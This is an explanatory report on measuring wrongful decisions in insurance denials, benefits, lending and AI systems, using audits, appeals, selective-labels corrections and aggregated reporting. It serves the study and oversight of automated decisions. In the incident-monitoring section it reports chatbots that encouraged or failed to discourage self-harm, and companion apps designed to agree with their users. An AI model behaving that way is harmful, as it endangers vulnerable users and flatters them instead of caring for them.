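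To avoid overburdening the insurers with the most denials, the auditors took only 50 cases from the two largest, which had issued 5,177 denials, but 120 from the nine smallest, which had issued 2,514. Each case from the two largest represented about 104 denials, and each case from the nine smallest about 21. The auditors weighted the cases accordingly, because otherwise the result would have mostly reflected small insurers.

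### Combining the audit with the appeals

Subtracting the appeals figure from the audit figure is valid only if both use the same standard for a wrong denial. If they do, a 13% error rate means 130 wrong denials per 1,000. Appeals corrected 93 of them, which leaves 37 among the 885 denials that nobody appealed, or about 4%. People would then be appealing most of the wrong denials and few of the right ones, and an insurer would have little reason to worry about the rest.

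The HHS Office of Inspector General's own figures suggest otherwise. Only 2.8% of the denials in its audit were both wrong and reversed within three months. Another 10.5% were wrong and still in place, which is 105 per 1,000 instead of 37. The subtraction can even give a negative number, because at the lower end of the audit's confidence interval only 89 denials per 1,000 were wrong, fewer than the 93 that insurers reversed.

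The two sources differ in several ways:

- **Year.** The audit covers 2019 and the appeal figures cover 2024. In between, the appeal rate rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, and from 2024 a new federal rule made clear that insurers may not be more restrictive than traditional Medicare.
- **Standard.** The auditors applied Medicare's coverage rules, while an insurer's staff may also apply its internal criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan. The auditors couldn't tell whether Medicare officials would have allowed some of these criteria.
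- **Documents.** Some appeals succeed only because of records that the original request lacked.
- **Partial reversals.** KFF counts an appeal as successful even if the insurer approves only part of the care.

A gap remains even when the figures come from the same year. In 2019 people appealed 75 of every 1,000 denials and won more than eight in ten of those appeals, or at least 60 reversals per 1,000 denials. The audit found only 28 per 1,000 that were both wrong and reversed, with an interval of 14 to 57. Some reversals came after the audit's three-month limit, and the 15 insurers were not the whole market, which could explain part of the gap. Still, many of the reversals were probably of denials the auditors would have considered correct. If so, even the lower bound of 93 for 2024 is too high.

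An insurer could avoid most of these problems by auditing unappealed denials from the same months as its appeals. Suppose reviewers examine 270 of them and find 30 wrong, or 11%. That implies about 98 wrong denials among all 885 that weren't appealed. Adding the 93 from appeals gives a total of about 191 per 1,000. The margin of error is about 33, so the range shrinks from 93–978 to 158–224. The same reviewers could check the 93 by judging a sample of appealed denials without knowing how the appeals had ended.

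### How many cases to review

The size of an audit depends on the margin of error that the organisation will accept. For a simple random sample, a 95% confidence interval with margin m needs roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

cases, where p is the expected error rate. With p = 0.13 and a margin of 4 percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.113 / 0.0016, or about 270. Halving the margin to 2 points takes four times as many cases, nearly 1,100. The total number of denials hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so an insurer with a million denials needs no larger an audit than one with 20,000.

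Real audits often need more cases than a simple random sample would. The inspector general's 247 cases produced an interval 10.4 points wide, whereas a simple random sample of that size would have given about 8.5. The auditors had only 50 cases from the two insurers that issued 42% of the denials, so chance had a large effect on that part of the estimate. A similar design would need about 400 cases for a margin of error of plus or minus 4 points. An organisation that wants a separate error rate for each region or type of care needs a sample of this size for each one.

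The same approach works for approvals. If 1% of approvals are wrongful, the organisation needs to review about 1,500 of them to estimate that rate to within half a percentage point. This review is expensive when each case needs a physician, but analysing appeals cannot replace it.

### When the labels depend on who objects

An audit of 270 denials would find about 35 errors, enough to estimate the error rate but few examples for training a model. The roughly 380,000 reversals a year in Medicare Advantage would provide far more examples, but they come only from denials that someone chose to appeal.

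Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017), which uses bail as its example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that person, so a model that predicts failures to appear has no outcomes for anyone the judge detained. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have long studied a similar problem under the name verification bias. If doctors send only some patients for the definitive test, a study of those patients can give a wrong estimate of a cheaper test's accuracy among all patients.

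In the bail example, an official decides which outcomes become visible, but with appeals the affected person does, often for reasons that aren't in the file. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) treats such hidden reasons as an identification problem, which a larger sample can't solve.

Retraining can make the problem worse. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, describe how speech recognition that works badly for non-native speakers may drive them away. The developer then collects data mainly from native speakers, and the next version works even worse for non-native speakers. People who keep losing appeals may likewise stop appealing, and the errors in their cases then disappear from the training data.

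### Weighting each successful appeal

One remedy is to let each successful appeal stand for the similar errors that nobody contested. Let e(x) be the appeal propensity of a person with recorded characteristics x whose denial was wrong. If such people appeal one wrongful denial in five, each of their successful appeals counts as five. Assuming that reviewers rule correctly, the estimated number of wrongful denials is

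N = Σ 1 / e(xᵢ)

where the sum runs over all successful appeals i. This is inverse-propensity weighting. The inspector general's auditors did much the same when they counted one case as 104 denials and another as 21. They had set those sampling rates themselves, however, whereas anyone who weights appeals has to estimate the propensities.

Suppose an insurer wrongly denies care to 1,000 patients who have relatives to help them and 1,000 who live alone. Patients with relatives appeal 20% of the time and those who live alone 4% of the time, and every appeal succeeds:

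| | Patients with relatives | Patients living alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeal propensity | 20% | 4% |
| Successful appeals | 200 | 40 |
| Weight | 5 | 25 |
| Weighted total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Typical chance variation in the weighted total | ±63 | ±155 |

Patients living alone suffered half of the errors but account for 17% of the corrections in the raw data. Engineers can correct this imbalance by using the weights in training, so that each correction from a patient living alone counts five times as much as one from a patient with relatives.

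Weighting increases the variance of the estimate. If patients decide independently, the number of appeals from those living alone will typically differ from 40 by about 6 by chance, and each extra appeal adds 25 errors to the estimate. By a common rule of thumb, the 240 weighted corrections give about as much precision as 133 equally weighted ones. Weighting also makes the estimate more sensitive to mistakes in the propensity. If the insurer puts the propensity for patients living alone at 2% instead of 4%, it will estimate 2,000 wrongful denials in that group instead of 1,000.

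Another 1,000 wrongly denied patients might have advanced dementia and nobody to act for them, so none of them would appeal. No weighting could recover these errors, because the patients' propensity to appeal is zero, the weight 1/0 is undefined, and there is no successful appeal to apply it to.

A group that never appeals can also be part of a larger group that does. If half the patients living alone have an 8% chance of appealing and the other half never appeal, the insurer still sees 40 appeals and a 4% average. Weighting each appeal by 25 gives the correct total of 1,000 errors, but the estimate includes only the kinds of error experienced by the half who sometimes appeal.

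*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions for an exact estimate from selective labels. The first is "strict overlap", which here means that every kind of person has some real chance of appealing. The second is that labels are missing at random among people with the same recorded characteristics. The second condition is weaker than assuming that appeals are random overall, because it allows patients living alone to appeal less often than others. It still requires that, among patients living alone, those with wrongful denials appeal no more often than those with correct ones.

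Appeals seem likely to break the second condition, since people have more reason to contest a denial that is wrong. In the 2019 audit's sample, insurers had reversed about 21% of the wrongful denials within three months (2.8% out of 13.3%), mostly after appeals. People appealed 7.5% of all Medicare Advantage denials that year. An analyst who knew only this general appeal rate would have weighted each reversal by 13 instead of 5. From 28 reversals per 1,000 denials, the analyst would have estimated 28 / 0.075 = 373 wrongful denials per 1,000, when the audit found 133. The 21% is uncertain because it rests on a handful of reversed cases.

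De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard adjustments for selective labels often fail even when the data include every relevant factor. They suggest using cases on which experts consistently agree to fill in some of the missing labels. For denials, those experts would need to be independent of the insurer. Staff who all insist on an X-ray before a CT scan are consistent, but the inspector general's physicians found that some of the scans they refused were medically necessary.

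### Learning from confirmed errors and unreviewed cases

Another method, called learning from positive and unlabelled data, trains a model on confirmed errors and on cases whose status is unknown. Here the confirmed errors, or positive cases, are denials that insurers reversed because they were wrong, and the unlabelled cases are denials that nobody appealed. The method's main advantage is that it doesn't treat the lack of an appeal as proof that a denial was correct.

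In the simplest version, every wrongful denial has the same chance c of ending in a successful appeal. The insurer trains a model to predict which denials will end that way and divides its predictions by c. If the model predicts a 2% chance that a denial will be successfully appealed and c is 20%, the denial has a 10% chance of being wrong.

This version misestimates the number of errors in each group when propensities differ between groups. In the example of patients with and without relatives, 240 of the 2,000 wrongful denials led to successful appeals, so c is 12% on average. Dividing each group's successful appeals by 12% gives 1,667 errors among patients with relatives and 333 among those living alone. The total is correct, but the split between the groups is as lopsided as in the raw data.

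*A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* describes versions that replace c with a propensity e(x) that depends on a case's characteristics. It gives the example of sick people, whose finances and severity of symptoms affect whether they visit a doctor. These versions could handle the two groups of patients correctly if somebody supplied the right propensities.

Appeal data can't establish the error rate or the share of errors that people contest without further assumptions. Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 requests and 40 denials end in successful appeals. It may have made 1,000 errors, a 10% error rate, of which people contested 4%, or 200 errors, a 2% error rate, of which they contested 20%. A random audit can distinguish these cases because the auditors can check what share of the errors they find had led to an appeal. The appeals counted as errors should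 leave out goodwill reversals and appeals won with new documents.

### Modelling the decision to appeal

Selection models try to account for the hidden reasons that weighting ignores. The economist James Heckman developed the best-known version in the 1970s to study wages, which researchers can observe only for people who have jobs. For appeals, the model consists of two rules:

- a person appeals if a(z) + u > 0
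- the denial is wrong if b(x) + v > 0

Here z and x are recorded facts, while u and v stand for everything unrecorded. The model estimates the correlation between u and v. If it is positive, the unrecorded factors that lead people to appeal tend to accompany wrongful denials, so the overturn rate overstates the error rate.

To estimate that correlation convincingly, the insurer needs a variable in z that affects whether people appeal but not whether the denial was wrong. It could create one by sending a short, simple appeal form to a random half of the people it turns down. Suppose 10% of people who get the ordinary form appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, while 20% of people who get the simple form appeal and 60% of those appeals succeed. Per 1,000 denials, the ordinary form leads to 100 appeals and 80 reversals, and the simple form leads to 200 appeals and 120 reversals. The 100 extra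 appeals therefore produce 40 extra reversals, a success rate of only 40%.

This is evidence that the people who appeal most readily have the strongest cases. The worst-case range narrows from 80–980 wrong denials per 1,000 to 120–920. But 800 people in every 1,000 didn't appeal even with the simple form, so the model has to extrapolate to them. Heckman-type models usually do this by assuming that u and v follow a normal distribution. Under that assumption, these figures give an overall error rate of about 15%.

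The data do not confirm the shape of the curve. The error rate might instead level off at 30% among the 800 people who did not appeal, perhaps because many of them were too ill to fill in a form. The overall rate would then be 36%, but the insurer would have received the same appeals. Reviewing even 50 of the 800 cases would probably show which estimate was closer, since the bell curve implies one or two errors in those 50 and the alternative implies about 15.

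## Using individual reports to find groups that are harmed more often

An organisation can sometimes find out which groups its errors harm most without knowing how many errors it makes. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing each group's share of the reports with its share of the people who could have reported. A report may be an appeal, a complaint or an entry in a public database. Using the method doesn't require training a model or ruling on any individual case, only knowing which groups the person who made each report belongs to.

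### A group's share of the reports

The comparison starts from a reference population, meaning everyone the system could have harmed. For a lender, this might be everyone who applied for a loan. Suppose 10,000 people applied and 2,000 of them (20%) belong to group G. The lender receives 400 complaints, of which 140 (35%) come from G. The group is over-represented among the complaints by a factor of 0.35 / 0.20 = 1.75.

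If the lender counted only refused applicants, the test would instead compare error rates among refusals. A lender that refused members of G twice as often as everyone else, but was wrong in the same share of refusals for both groups, would pass.

Call the group's share of the population μ⁰ and its share of the reports μ. The test asks whether μ is greater than β × μ⁰, where β is a factor that the organisation chooses. A group can exceed that threshold because the lender harms its members more often or because they complain more readily. To separate these explanations, Dai and colleagues use the report-to-incidence ratio, which is the number of reports divided by the number of harms. It counts unjustified reports as well as justified ones. If R means that a person reports and Y that the person was harmed, the ratios for the whole population and for the group are:

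ρ = P(R) / P(Y) and ρ(G) = P(R | G) / P(Y | G)

The group's relative risk, RR, is its rate of harm divided by the average rate, or P(Y | G) / P(Y). Bayes' rule then gives:

μ / μ⁰ = P(R | G) / P(R) = (ρ(G) / ρ) × RR

If the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the average, and the group is over-represented in the reports by a factor of at least β, its relative risk must be at least β / b. In Dai and colleagues' example, β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, so the group suffers harm at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average. The value of b has to come from outside the reports. If the group might file 75% more reports per harm than average, the bound falls to 1 and the reports are not evidence of unequal treatment.

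The test can miss a group whose members seldom report. Suppose 10,000 patients request care and 2,000 of them live alone. The insurer wrongly denies care to 20% of the patients living alone and 10% of the others. As in the earlier propensity-weighting example, patients living alone appeal 4% of these denials and those with relatives appeal 20%. Nobody else appeals.

| | Patients living alone | Patients with relatives |
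|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients | 20% | 80% |
| Wrongful denials | 400 | 800 |
| Appeals | 16 | 160 |
| Share of appeals | 9% | 91% |
| Over-representation | 0.45 | 1.14 |
| True relative risk | 1.67 | 0.83 |

With β set at 1.1 and enough appeals, the test would flag the patients with relatives, even though the insurer harms them less often than average. The formula still holds, because these patients file 1.36 times as many appeals per harm as average, and 1.1 / 1.36 is 0.81. But an analyst who assumed that everyone reports equally readily would wrongly conclude that the insurer harms these patients more often than average. No value of β above 1 would flag the patients living alone, so a group that isn't flagged may still be treated unfairly.

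### From over-representation to a rate of harm

With stronger assumptions, the same reports can also give a minimum for how often the system harms members of a group. This requires separate figures for true and false reports. Let t be the rate at which harmed members of the group report and f the rate at which unharmed members report, each divided by the average reporting rate in the whole population. If IR is the share of the group that was harmed, then:

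μ / μ⁰ = t × IR + f × (1 − IR)

As long as t is greater than f, a group over-represented by at least β must therefore have:

IR ≥ (β − f) / (t − f)

Dai and colleagues give an example in which β is 1.5, harmed members report at twice the average rate, and unharmed members report at the average rate. At least (1.5 − 1) / (2 − 1), or half, of the group must then have been harmed. This result depends heavily on t and f, which cannot be determined from the reports alone. If harmed members report at 30 times the average rate and unharmed members never report, the same β implies that only 1.5 / 30, or 5%, of the group was harmed. Appeals are probably closer to the second case, because people who got what they asked for have nothing to appeal.

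### Checking after every report

Reports arrive one at a time, so an organisation that wants an early warning will keep checking them. Ordinary significance tests are designed for a single check. If such a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, repeating it at ten evenly spaced points raises the chance to about 19%, and with unlimited checks a false alarm becomes almost certain. A sequential test limits the overall chance of a false alarm, however many times the organisation checks.

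The most useful version in the paper works like a series of bets. If G makes up 10% of the population and β is 2, the test checks whether more than 20% of reports come from G. It starts with $1, which it multiplies by 1.8 after each report from G and by 0.8 after each report from anyone else. If exactly 20% of reports come from G, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $10 is at most one in ten. If 40% of reports come from G, the money typically reaches $10 after about 23 reports. The published method also adjusts the size of the bets as reports come in.

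Testing more groups creates more chances for a false alarm, so the researchers use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of groups. With 29 groups, the money for any one of them must reach $290 instead of $10. In the example, this raises the number of reports needed from about 23 to about 56, or to about 70 with 115 groups. Group size matters far more, and the test takes longest to flag small minorities. A group that makes up 1% of the population and 4% of the reports is just as over-represented as the group in the example, but the test would need about 715 reports to flag it.

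### Vaccine side effects

Dai and colleagues first tried the method on the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which collects reports of illness after vaccination from patients, health workers and manufacturers. The researchers selected reports about COVID-19 vaccines that mentioned myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and processed them in the order they arrived. They used official vaccination figures to calculate the population shares of 29 groups defined by age and sex, and allowed a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

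With β at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Raising β to 3 delayed these alarms only to 80 and 302 reports. A simpler test that counts reports has only an approximate error guarantee, but it flagged the young men after 34 reports, on 22 February. Studies later confirmed the pattern in young men.

The researchers knew which illness to look for, although they point out that doctors' case reports might have suggested it in early 2021. They chose β = 2 on the assumption that the unharmed members of any group report at no more than twice the average rate. Under that assumption, the formula for IR implies only that some members of a flagged group had myocarditis after vaccination. Young men get myocarditis more often than most people even without a vaccine, so their over-representation was a reason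 to investigate but did not prove that the vaccine was the cause. Existing vaccine monitoring usually compares reports with the historical rate of the illness, which helps with this problem.

### Refused mortgages

The researchers had no reports for mortgages, so they simulated them. In 2021 the news site The Markup found that racial disparities in US mortgage approvals persisted after allowing for applicants' finances. Dai and colleagues took the same 2019 data for three of the largest lenders and divided the roughly 183,000 applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They defined harm as being refused a mortgage despite having a healthy debt-to-income ratio.

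They then assumed three patterns of complaint among refused applicants. In the first, the complaint rate fell from 90% among those with healthy finances to 10% among those with the weakest. In the second, everyone complained, and the third reversed the first. The table gives the number of complaints before the betting test flagged its first group, averaged over 100 random orderings.

| Who complains | β = 1.2 | β = 1.4 | β = 1.6 | β = 1.8 | Highest ρ(G) / ρ |
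|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1,542 | 4,157 | 16,425 | 1.4 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1,073 | 2,714 | 9,977 | 2.3 |
| Mostly applicants with weak finances | 403 | 718 | 1,688 | 4,629 | 2.7 |

(In one of the 100 orderings behind the figure of 16,425, the test had raised no alarm after 40,000 complaints.)

Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 multiplied the number of complaints needed by 11 to 26. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a low β and rerunning the test with higher values, which is statistically valid for this kind of test. The first group the betting test flagged had an average relative risk between 1.65 and 1.98, depending on the settings, so the test did find groups that lenders had treated worse. The simpler counting test was faster but less reliable. With β at 1.6 and complaints mostly from applicants with weak finances, it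 needed only 271 complaints, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of just 1.05.

The betting test did better here than the theory guarantees. When every refused applicant complained, one group had a report-to-incidence ratio 2.3 times the average. A flag at β = 1.8 would guarantee only that the group's relative risk was at least 1.8 / 2.3 = 0.78, which is compatible with better treatment than average. The test also had an easier task in the simulation than it would in real life, because the chance that a refused applicant complained depended only on finances. Illness, isolation and not knowing about the right to appeal also stop people from complaining, and these may be most common in the groups that a lender treats worst.

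Even a correct flag doesn't identify which refusals were wrong, so it supplies no labels. But the lender could use the flag to decide where a random audit is most urgent.

### A reporting system for AI products

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending the approach to AI systems in general. People affected by a system would report specific experiences with it, an administrator would combine the reports over time, and certain patterns would trigger action. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity. A developer can fix the product but may prefer to ignore or conceal what it finds. An outsider has to rely on publicity or legal pressure, and may run out of money.

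The contents of a report would depend on the harm. Applicants assessed by a lending algorithm might give their demographic details and say why they suspect discrimination. Chatbot users could submit a transcript and describe what went wrong, including problems that developed over several weeks, since some harms build up slowly. A report could also record how serious the problem was and what the system should have done instead.

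This proposal differs from ordinary complaint handling because it combines reports. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint in its database to the company concerned, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from analysing the complaints together, although academics have found worrying patterns in them. At VAERS, by contrast, officials look for illnesses that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. Most appeals processes resemble the complaints database, because they end when the individual gets an answer.

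*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, makes a similar proposal for a government reporting system. Companies would initially have to report only narrowly defined, severe events, while reporting lesser harms would be voluntary. The paper argues that broader requirements could discourage participation or overwhelm regulators with poor data. This approach would suit rare disasters, but the mandatory reports might never reveal a slightly higher rate of wrongful refusals in one group, because no single refusal would be severe enough to report.

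### Why raw incident counts mislead

Two public catalogues of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, rely mostly on news stories and cover any AI system anywhere. One entry describes New Orleans police using banned facial recognition software, but not a particular mistake the software made. Adding up such entries can show which kinds of event reach the news, but it reveals little about how any one system behaves.

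A rising count is especially hard to interpret. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that it combines three things:

reports = exposure × harm per exposure × reports per harm

Exposure means the number of opportunities for harm, such as loan applications or conversations. The test for over-represented groups must account for the same three factors. It accounts for exposure by using each group's share of the reference population, and for differences in reporting by assuming a limit b on them. Publicity that doubled every group's reports would double a raw count without changing any group's share of the reports.

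Mengesha and colleagues illustrate the problem with US users who discussed suicide or self-harm with chatbots. They estimate that there were 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of the conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of harmful conversations thus rose by a factor of about 1.7, while their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12. Someone who looked only at the database might conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous to talk to.

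The estimates are rough. They apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, including companion apps that are popular with teenagers and designed to agree with their users. The failure rates come from OpenAI's tests on "challenging" conversations, so they probably overstate the harm in both years. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimate a 59% probability that exposure was rising while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% probability that both were rising. In the remaining cases, the trend was too weak to classify.

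News catalogues also cover some harms more than others. They are likely to include a shocking chatbot reply to an English-speaking user, but not a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, because the model's victims may never learn of the pattern and journalists may never report it. The OECD monitor can also count one event more than once, since it may treat articles published more than four days apart as separate incidents.

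### Trials with Reddit posts and doctors' feedback

In June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public system of aggregated reporting for AI in mainstream use, but researchers have tried parts of the idea on existing feedback.

In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They used software to sort the posts into topics and a sequential test to check whether particular topics were becoming more common. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy began to rise soon after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024. The test would have raised an alert on 29 October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the effects on users' emotional health. The project's website now updates the analysis daily.

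The alert showed that a topic was growing, but not that anyone had been harmed. About a fifth of the therapy posts described a positive effect on the writer's life. The researchers chose the therapy topic with hindsight, and the test raised no alert when they used topics the software had learned from the first 16 weeks of posts. Reddit users are not representative of ChatGPT's users, and people tend to post about what seems new or upsetting. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30% of complaints about the change involved emotional support or attachment, although only about 2% of ChatGPT messages concerned these. The difference could reflect how much those users cared, how readily they posted, or both.

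The closest thing to a real reporting system was in a large US hospital network, where doctors could comment on medical notes that an AI scribe drafted by listening to appointments. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 50,123 of these appointments between June 2024 and October 2025. Doctors left written feedback on 467 of them, or 0.9%. The researchers set aside 77 comments on matters such as formatting and grouped the rest by topic. The largest group, with 72 comments, concerned medication errors, including wrong doses and misspelled drug names.

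These comments are good evidence that such errors occurred, but not of how common they were. Only 55 of the 470 doctors left any written feedback, and one of them left 151 comments. The second-largest group of comments, about sleep medicine, seems to come largely from one sleep specialist. Dai and colleagues warn that a note without comments wasn't necessarily safe, since a doctor may correct a mistake without reporting it.

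The hospital study did not use the betting test, which would have worked poorly with this feedback. The test assumes that reports are independent, but one persistent doctor could file many of them. In the worked example with 29 groups, ten consecutive reports from G turn $1 into $357, enough to raise the alarm, and a single doctor could file all ten. Counting each doctor only once would prevent this, but would leave 55 reports, fewer than the test needed to flag young men in the vaccine data.

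## Deciding what to repair: the case, the rule or the model

When appeals or complaints reveal a cluster of similar mistakes, somebody has to decide what to change, and retraining the model is only one option. Meta could have dealt with the Colombian cartoon by deleting an entry from a list, and after the breast cancer ruling Facebook rewrote a guideline and improved its classifier. An organisation that picks the wrong repair may spend months retraining a model when the fault is in the instructions it was given.

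### One cluster, four possible faults

Suppose a city pays a rent allowance to people who earn less than €1,500 a month. Software reads their bank statements, classifies each deposit as income or something else, and stops the allowance when income passes the limit. In three months, reviewers overturn 60 of these decisions. In every one, the software had stopped the allowance because of a single large deposit.

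The city first sets aside reversals, such as procedural wins, whose outcome codes give no information about the original decision. It then gives the remaining files to two experienced caseworkers who don't know what the software or the reviewer decided. They decide each case twice, first from the written rule and the original file, and then with everything the claimant added on appeal.

| The caseworkers' answer | Likely fault | Repair |
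|---|---|---|
| Continue the allowance, on the original file alone | The software misapplied the rule | Correct the model |
| Stop it on the original file, but continue it with the new evidence | Facts were missing | Change what the city collects |
| Stop it either way, though the reviewer found this wrong and others are in the same position | The rule is wrong | Rewrite the rule, then relabel old cases and retrain |
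| Stop it either way, and the circumstances are unlikely to recur | The case was unique | Correct only the case |

If the caseworkers disagree with each other about many of the files, the rule is probably unclear and needs rewording before anyone trains a model on it.

Suppose a claimant's friend repaid a €2,000 loan. The bank statement describes the deposit as a loan repayment, and the rule excludes loan repayments from income. The software had the information it needed but still got the answer wrong, so the city should correct the model with properly labelled deposits of this kind.

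Another claimant's bank statement shows only a transfer from someone with his surname. On appeal, he proves that his sister was paying her share of their mother's funeral. Retraining the model can't fix this error, because the same entry could also record wages from a family business. The city should instead ask claimants about large unexplained deposits before it stops their allowance.

A third claimant is a cleaner whose employer paid her €900 a month for six months, €500 a month less than it owed, and then paid the missing €3,000 at once. The city's rule counts income in the month it arrives, so the software applied the rule correctly when it stopped her allowance. The reviewer overturned the decision because the law counts wages in the months they were earned, which puts her income at €1,400 a month. The rule conflicts with the law, so the city has to rewrite the rule first.

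If the city retrains the model under the old rule, the training data will contain contradictory answers. Suppose 1,000 people received back pay like this, 30 of them appealed and won, and the data still label the other 970 as "stop". A model trained on these nearly identical cases will estimate a 3% chance that the right answer is "continue", and will go on stopping allowances. Giving the 30 reversals more weight could make matters worse, because training would then favour any detail that happens to distinguish them from the rest, such as living in a district where more people appeal. Once the city has a new rule, it can apply that rule to all 1,000 files, correct the labels and repay the 970 people who never appealed.

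The last claimant inherited €8,000 in the week that a fire destroyed her home, and the reviewer used a hardship power to continue her allowance. The city should pay her without changing the rule or the model. It should still record why she won, because several similar cases would suggest that the rule needs an exception for disasters.

A real cluster may contain all four kinds of case. The city should then deal with the rule first and the model last, since a new rule changes the right answers and perhaps which facts matter. The caseworkers share their office's habits and may not notice that a familiar rule is unlawful, so a suspected fault in the rule should go to someone who knows the law well enough to judge the rule and has the authority to change it.

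### How the Social Security Appeals Council recorded its reasons

The US Social Security Administration developed a similar way of diagnosing errors, although in decisions made by human judges. Someone refused disability benefits can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, and then ask the agency's Appeals Council to review the judge's decision. The Council may replace the decision or remand the case (send it back for a new decision). *A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) describes how the Council learned from these reviews. It is an insider's account, because Gerald Ray was a senior judge on the Council and helped design the system.

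Council members had noticed for years that the most common reasons for remands hardly changed. Judges were not learning to avoid the errors from remands or from reports based on small random samples. The members knew from experience which mistakes were common, but they had no data to persuade the agency to change its policies.

Ray and his colleagues therefore drew a decision tree of the steps a judge should follow to reach any of about 2,000 possible outcomes in a disability claim. From March 2008, Council staff answered questions based on the tree whenever they reviewed a disability case. More than 500 questions cover medical evidence, the applicant's capacity for work and the use of agency policy, and a reviewer answers only those that apply. From 2009, staff also recorded the reasons that federal courts gave for sending cases back.

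The Council's response depended on how widespread an error was. When particular judges kept making a mistake, it could send them training on that point instead of training every judge. By 2012 it had identified 170 types of error, and it began linking training modules to an online tool in which judges could compare their work with their colleagues'. When nearly all judges had trouble with the same policy, the Council took this as a sign that the policy was unclear, and it used colour-coded charts to find such policies. The same comparison would help with software. If human reviewers and several different models all have trouble applying the same rule, its wording is more likely to be the cause than a defect in any of the models.

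The Council also reviewed cases that had not been appealed. From late 2010, a new quality division drew between 3,500 and 7,100 of these a year at random. By 2015 most of them were awards of benefits, so the reviews could find wrongful approvals. The Council hoped to add unappealed denials. Its staff also worked with data scientists on software that searched for other cases likely to contain known errors, and a person then reviewed each case the software found.

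Ray and Lubbers report large improvements. Remands fell from 21.8% of the requests that the Council decided in the 2010 fiscal year to 14.3% in 2014. In a separate review of judges who decided many cases and approved most of them, the agency's inspector general found quality problems in 66% of decisions from 2010 and 28% from 2013. The later figures, from the Social Security Administration's *AC Remands as a Percentage of all AC Dispositions*, are less encouraging:

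| Fiscal year | Requests decided | Remands | Remand rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 102,062 | 22,215 | 21.8% |
| 2013 | 176,251 | 30,154 | 17.1% |
| 2017 | 160,776 | 16,731 | 10.4% |
| 2024 | 73,834 | 13,330 | 18.1% |

Between 2010 and 2013 the number of remands rose by 36%. The remand rate fell only because the Council decided 73% more requests, and the mix of cases may have changed. By 2024 most of the improvement had disappeared. The Council also chooses which cases to send back, so its remand rate depends on its own strictness as well as on the judges' accuracy. The courts provide a more independent measure. The number of cases they sent back equalled 49.5% of the number they received in 2010, 37.2% in 2013 and 47.4% in 2014, the last year that Ray and Lubbers cover.

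The Council can also be wrong when it finds that a judge made a mistake. Under the Social Security Administration's *Appeals Council Feedback Initiative* (2023), a judge can object that a remand order was unclear, inconsistent with policy or based on an insignificant error. In one of the agency's examples, the Council overlooked a document in the file. The judge must still reconsider the case as ordered, but the Council may respond to the objection by recommending new training or a change of policy. An organisation that trains models on appeal outcomes could let its engineers and original decision-makers question doubtful labels in the same way.

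### A randomised test of quality review

The Appeals Council's reforms had no comparison group, so it is hard to know what would have happened without them. Better evidence on quality review comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over US veterans' benefits. For nearly 15 years, the Board had a team of lawyers check a random 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions. When the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before issuing it.

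The lawyers checked drafts chosen at random, so *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) could treat the programme as an experiment. The study used records of almost 600,000 cases and found that the checks had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court sent cases back.

This may be because the Board calculated its official accuracy rate from the same checks, so any extra errors the lawyers flagged would have made the Board look worse. The Board kept reporting 94% accuracy. David Ames, a co-author who had once run the review office, called this an "essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems", according to Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* (2019). Ho and Marcus, in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, argue that the programme gave the Board no incentive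 to improve. A later review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the Board still had not fully assessed the underlying causes of common errors.

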